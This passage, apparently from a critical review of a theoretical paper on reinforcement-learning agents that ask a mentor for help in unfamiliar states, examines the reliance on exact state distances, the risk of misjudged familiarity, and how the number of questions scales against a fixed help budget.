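The asking rule relies on exact distances between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. However, they point out that the agent needs only one number, the distance to the nearest relevant state, and that this is easier to get than a full encoding of everything that matters.

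It is easier, but an error in that number can be fatal. Suppose somebody polishes the table. The camera image looks the same, so the agent finds a familiar state close by and pushes the mug as hard as before, and the mug slides off. The theorem excludes this case because two states that look identical but call for different actions violate local generalization for every $L$. PAINT's classifier has a similar weakness with new kinds of traps, but there a missed trap wastes time until the next reset, while here there are no resets.

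### Fewer questions per step, but no limit in total

The number of questions grows sublinearly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed budget. By the formula in the table, an agent would use up 1,000 questions in about 10,000 steps in one dimension and about 1,400 steps in ten dimensions.

The designer can choose smaller values of $k$ and larger values of $\varepsilon$ to fit a budget, but the agent then makes more mistakes and loses more from each one. In one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, splitting a budget of $B$ questions evenly between random checks and unfamiliar states gives a regret bound of $4T^2/B^2$. This is below $T$, the most that the agent can lose, only if $B$ is greater than $2\sqrt{T}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the budget is more than 2,000 questions for a million steps, or more than 20,000 for a hundred million.

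Asking questions may still be practical where resets are not, since showing the agent its next action can take a few seconds and fetching a mug takes longer. The theorems suit a designer who limits the average amount of help per step, because that average falls towards zero. If the run is open-ended and the total amount of help has a fixed limit, the theorems give a guarantee only in the finite case, where the agent can eventually ask about every state.
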